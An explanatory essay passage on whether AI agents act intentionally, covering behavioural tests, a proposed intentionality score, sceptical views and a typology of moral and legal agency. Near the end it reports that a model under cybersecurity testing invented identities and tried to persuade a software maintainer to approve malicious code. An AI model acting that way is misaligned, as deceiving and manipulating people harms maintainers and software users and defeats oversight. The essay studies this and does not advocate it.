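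We can use the same idea to test whether an agent intends to repeat itself. Suppose someone asks it to measure the temperature of an oven five times and report the average. If we add four measurements to its text and it takes just one more, this suggests that it was aiming for five. An agent caught in a loop might take five more, or fifty. To repeat itself on purpose in this way, an agent needs a record of how many measurements there are.

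### Later uses of the definition

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned the behavioural test into a set of benchmarks and concluded that language models can have consistent intentions to cause helpful and harmless outcomes. The benchmarks improve on single conversations, where replies might differ by chance.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition differently, counting an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This may be useful for judging developers, but it is evidence of their intentions and not necessarily the machine's. For example, the card above the café's coffee machine has no intentions, although the person who wrote it did.

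Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one textbook calls the search for one "the road to hell". It also describes an older definition by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who explain intention in terms of persistent goals. A goal can persist only if something preserves it, so memory would matter more under that definition than under the one by Ward and colleagues.

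Memory directly affects a score that Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. An evaluator rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence, and averages the ratings. The average places the system in one of five levels, which indicate how much human oversight it may need. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a contract-writing program that scores 3.0, just enough for the second-highest level. If limiting its memory lowered its temporal commitment by one point, the average would drop to 2.8 and the program would fall one level.

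The score measures something useful, but it is an odd measure of intention because a system with zero for purpose and top marks for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has yet validated the score, and they don't offer it as a test of consciousness or responsibility.

Anscombe's test would be simpler to apply, since we could ask an agent why it made a call, but a language model can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part in the call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence, and notes that there is little evidence about how memory and tools affect questions like these. We can at least check an agent's answer as we would check Ines's. If the agent says it is opening a file to find an address, it should not open the file when someone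 has already given it the address.

### The sceptical view

Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. They prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, while people still set its objectives and limits. They warn against what they call linguistic pareidolia, in which people may sense a mind behind fluent sentences just as they see faces in clouds.

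Their survey includes a dispute about whether language models intend to communicate. Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3 did not, because it had no communicative goals or motivations and couldn't take part in a joint activity. Attah replied that a model may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because it selects from a system of possible expressions. Freire and colleagues doubt that having many possible outputs is enough. This seems right, since a pair of dice also has many possible outcomes.

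Such arguments are less convincing if the claim is that a goal can't belong to a system because people specified it. Someone gave Maeve her wish to escape, but she still tried to escape on purpose. Ines's employer decided she should sell coffee, and she sells it on purpose too. We need to know how the goal affects what the system does, as well as where it came from.

Adding memory would not by itself persuade the sceptics. Freire and colleagues think a chatbot that appears to remember its users can strengthen the illusion of understanding or intention. More flexible behaviour would not be enough either, because they want independent theoretical and empirical support for any claim that a machine has intentions. Goals the system generated itself and real participation in shared activities would be relevant, though philosophers disagree about how strong this evidence would be.

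### Intention, consciousness and responsibility

A machine might have intentions without being conscious. List defines consciousness as having experiences from a first-person point of view, and free will as a capacity that others can identify from the outside, so he thinks a machine could in principle have free will without feeling anything. O'Brien tentatively suggests that intentional agents must have experiences, which would rule this out. Freire and colleagues report a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that they would by 2034. If O'Brien is right, the chance that AI systems act intentionally can be no higher than these estimates, whereas on List's view it could be.

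Both sides of the debate hold that responsibility requires more than intention. List says that a responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack even if they make choices. Keshet says that a responsible agent must be able to answer for what it does. Even if Keshet is right that language models can't do that, they might still send an email on purpose, though his separate claim about intrinsic intentionality would cast doubt on this too.

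Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates moral agency from legal agency. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions, which need not be intentional. Fourie also asks whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether it is human. The answers give eight combinations:

| Nature | Mode | Human or not | Example | Status |
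|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who breaks a promise | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that owns property | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for a war | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
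| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral duties | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system with legal liability | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

Fourie thinks that no AI system is likely to meet the high standard for moral agency. But he thinks lawmakers may have to consider individual legal agency for machines, mainly because AI systems may adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them, which makes it difficult to trace their actions to a particular person. In his example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

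This looks like deception for a purpose, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution about such descriptions. To deceive someone, a system must privately represent the truth while giving false information. The test by Ward and colleagues could provide further evidence about the model's purpose. If the model stopped inventing identities once someone had approved the code, this would suggest that it had invented them to get approval.

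More memory or flexibility would not automatically change an AI system's place in Fourie's typology. It might make the system harder to supervise, giving lawmakers more reason to act, but legal status depends on what the law recognises. If the law recognised a software agent that buys supplies for the café, a court could hold it to fourteen identical orders of coffee beans without deciding whether it had placed any of them on purpose.
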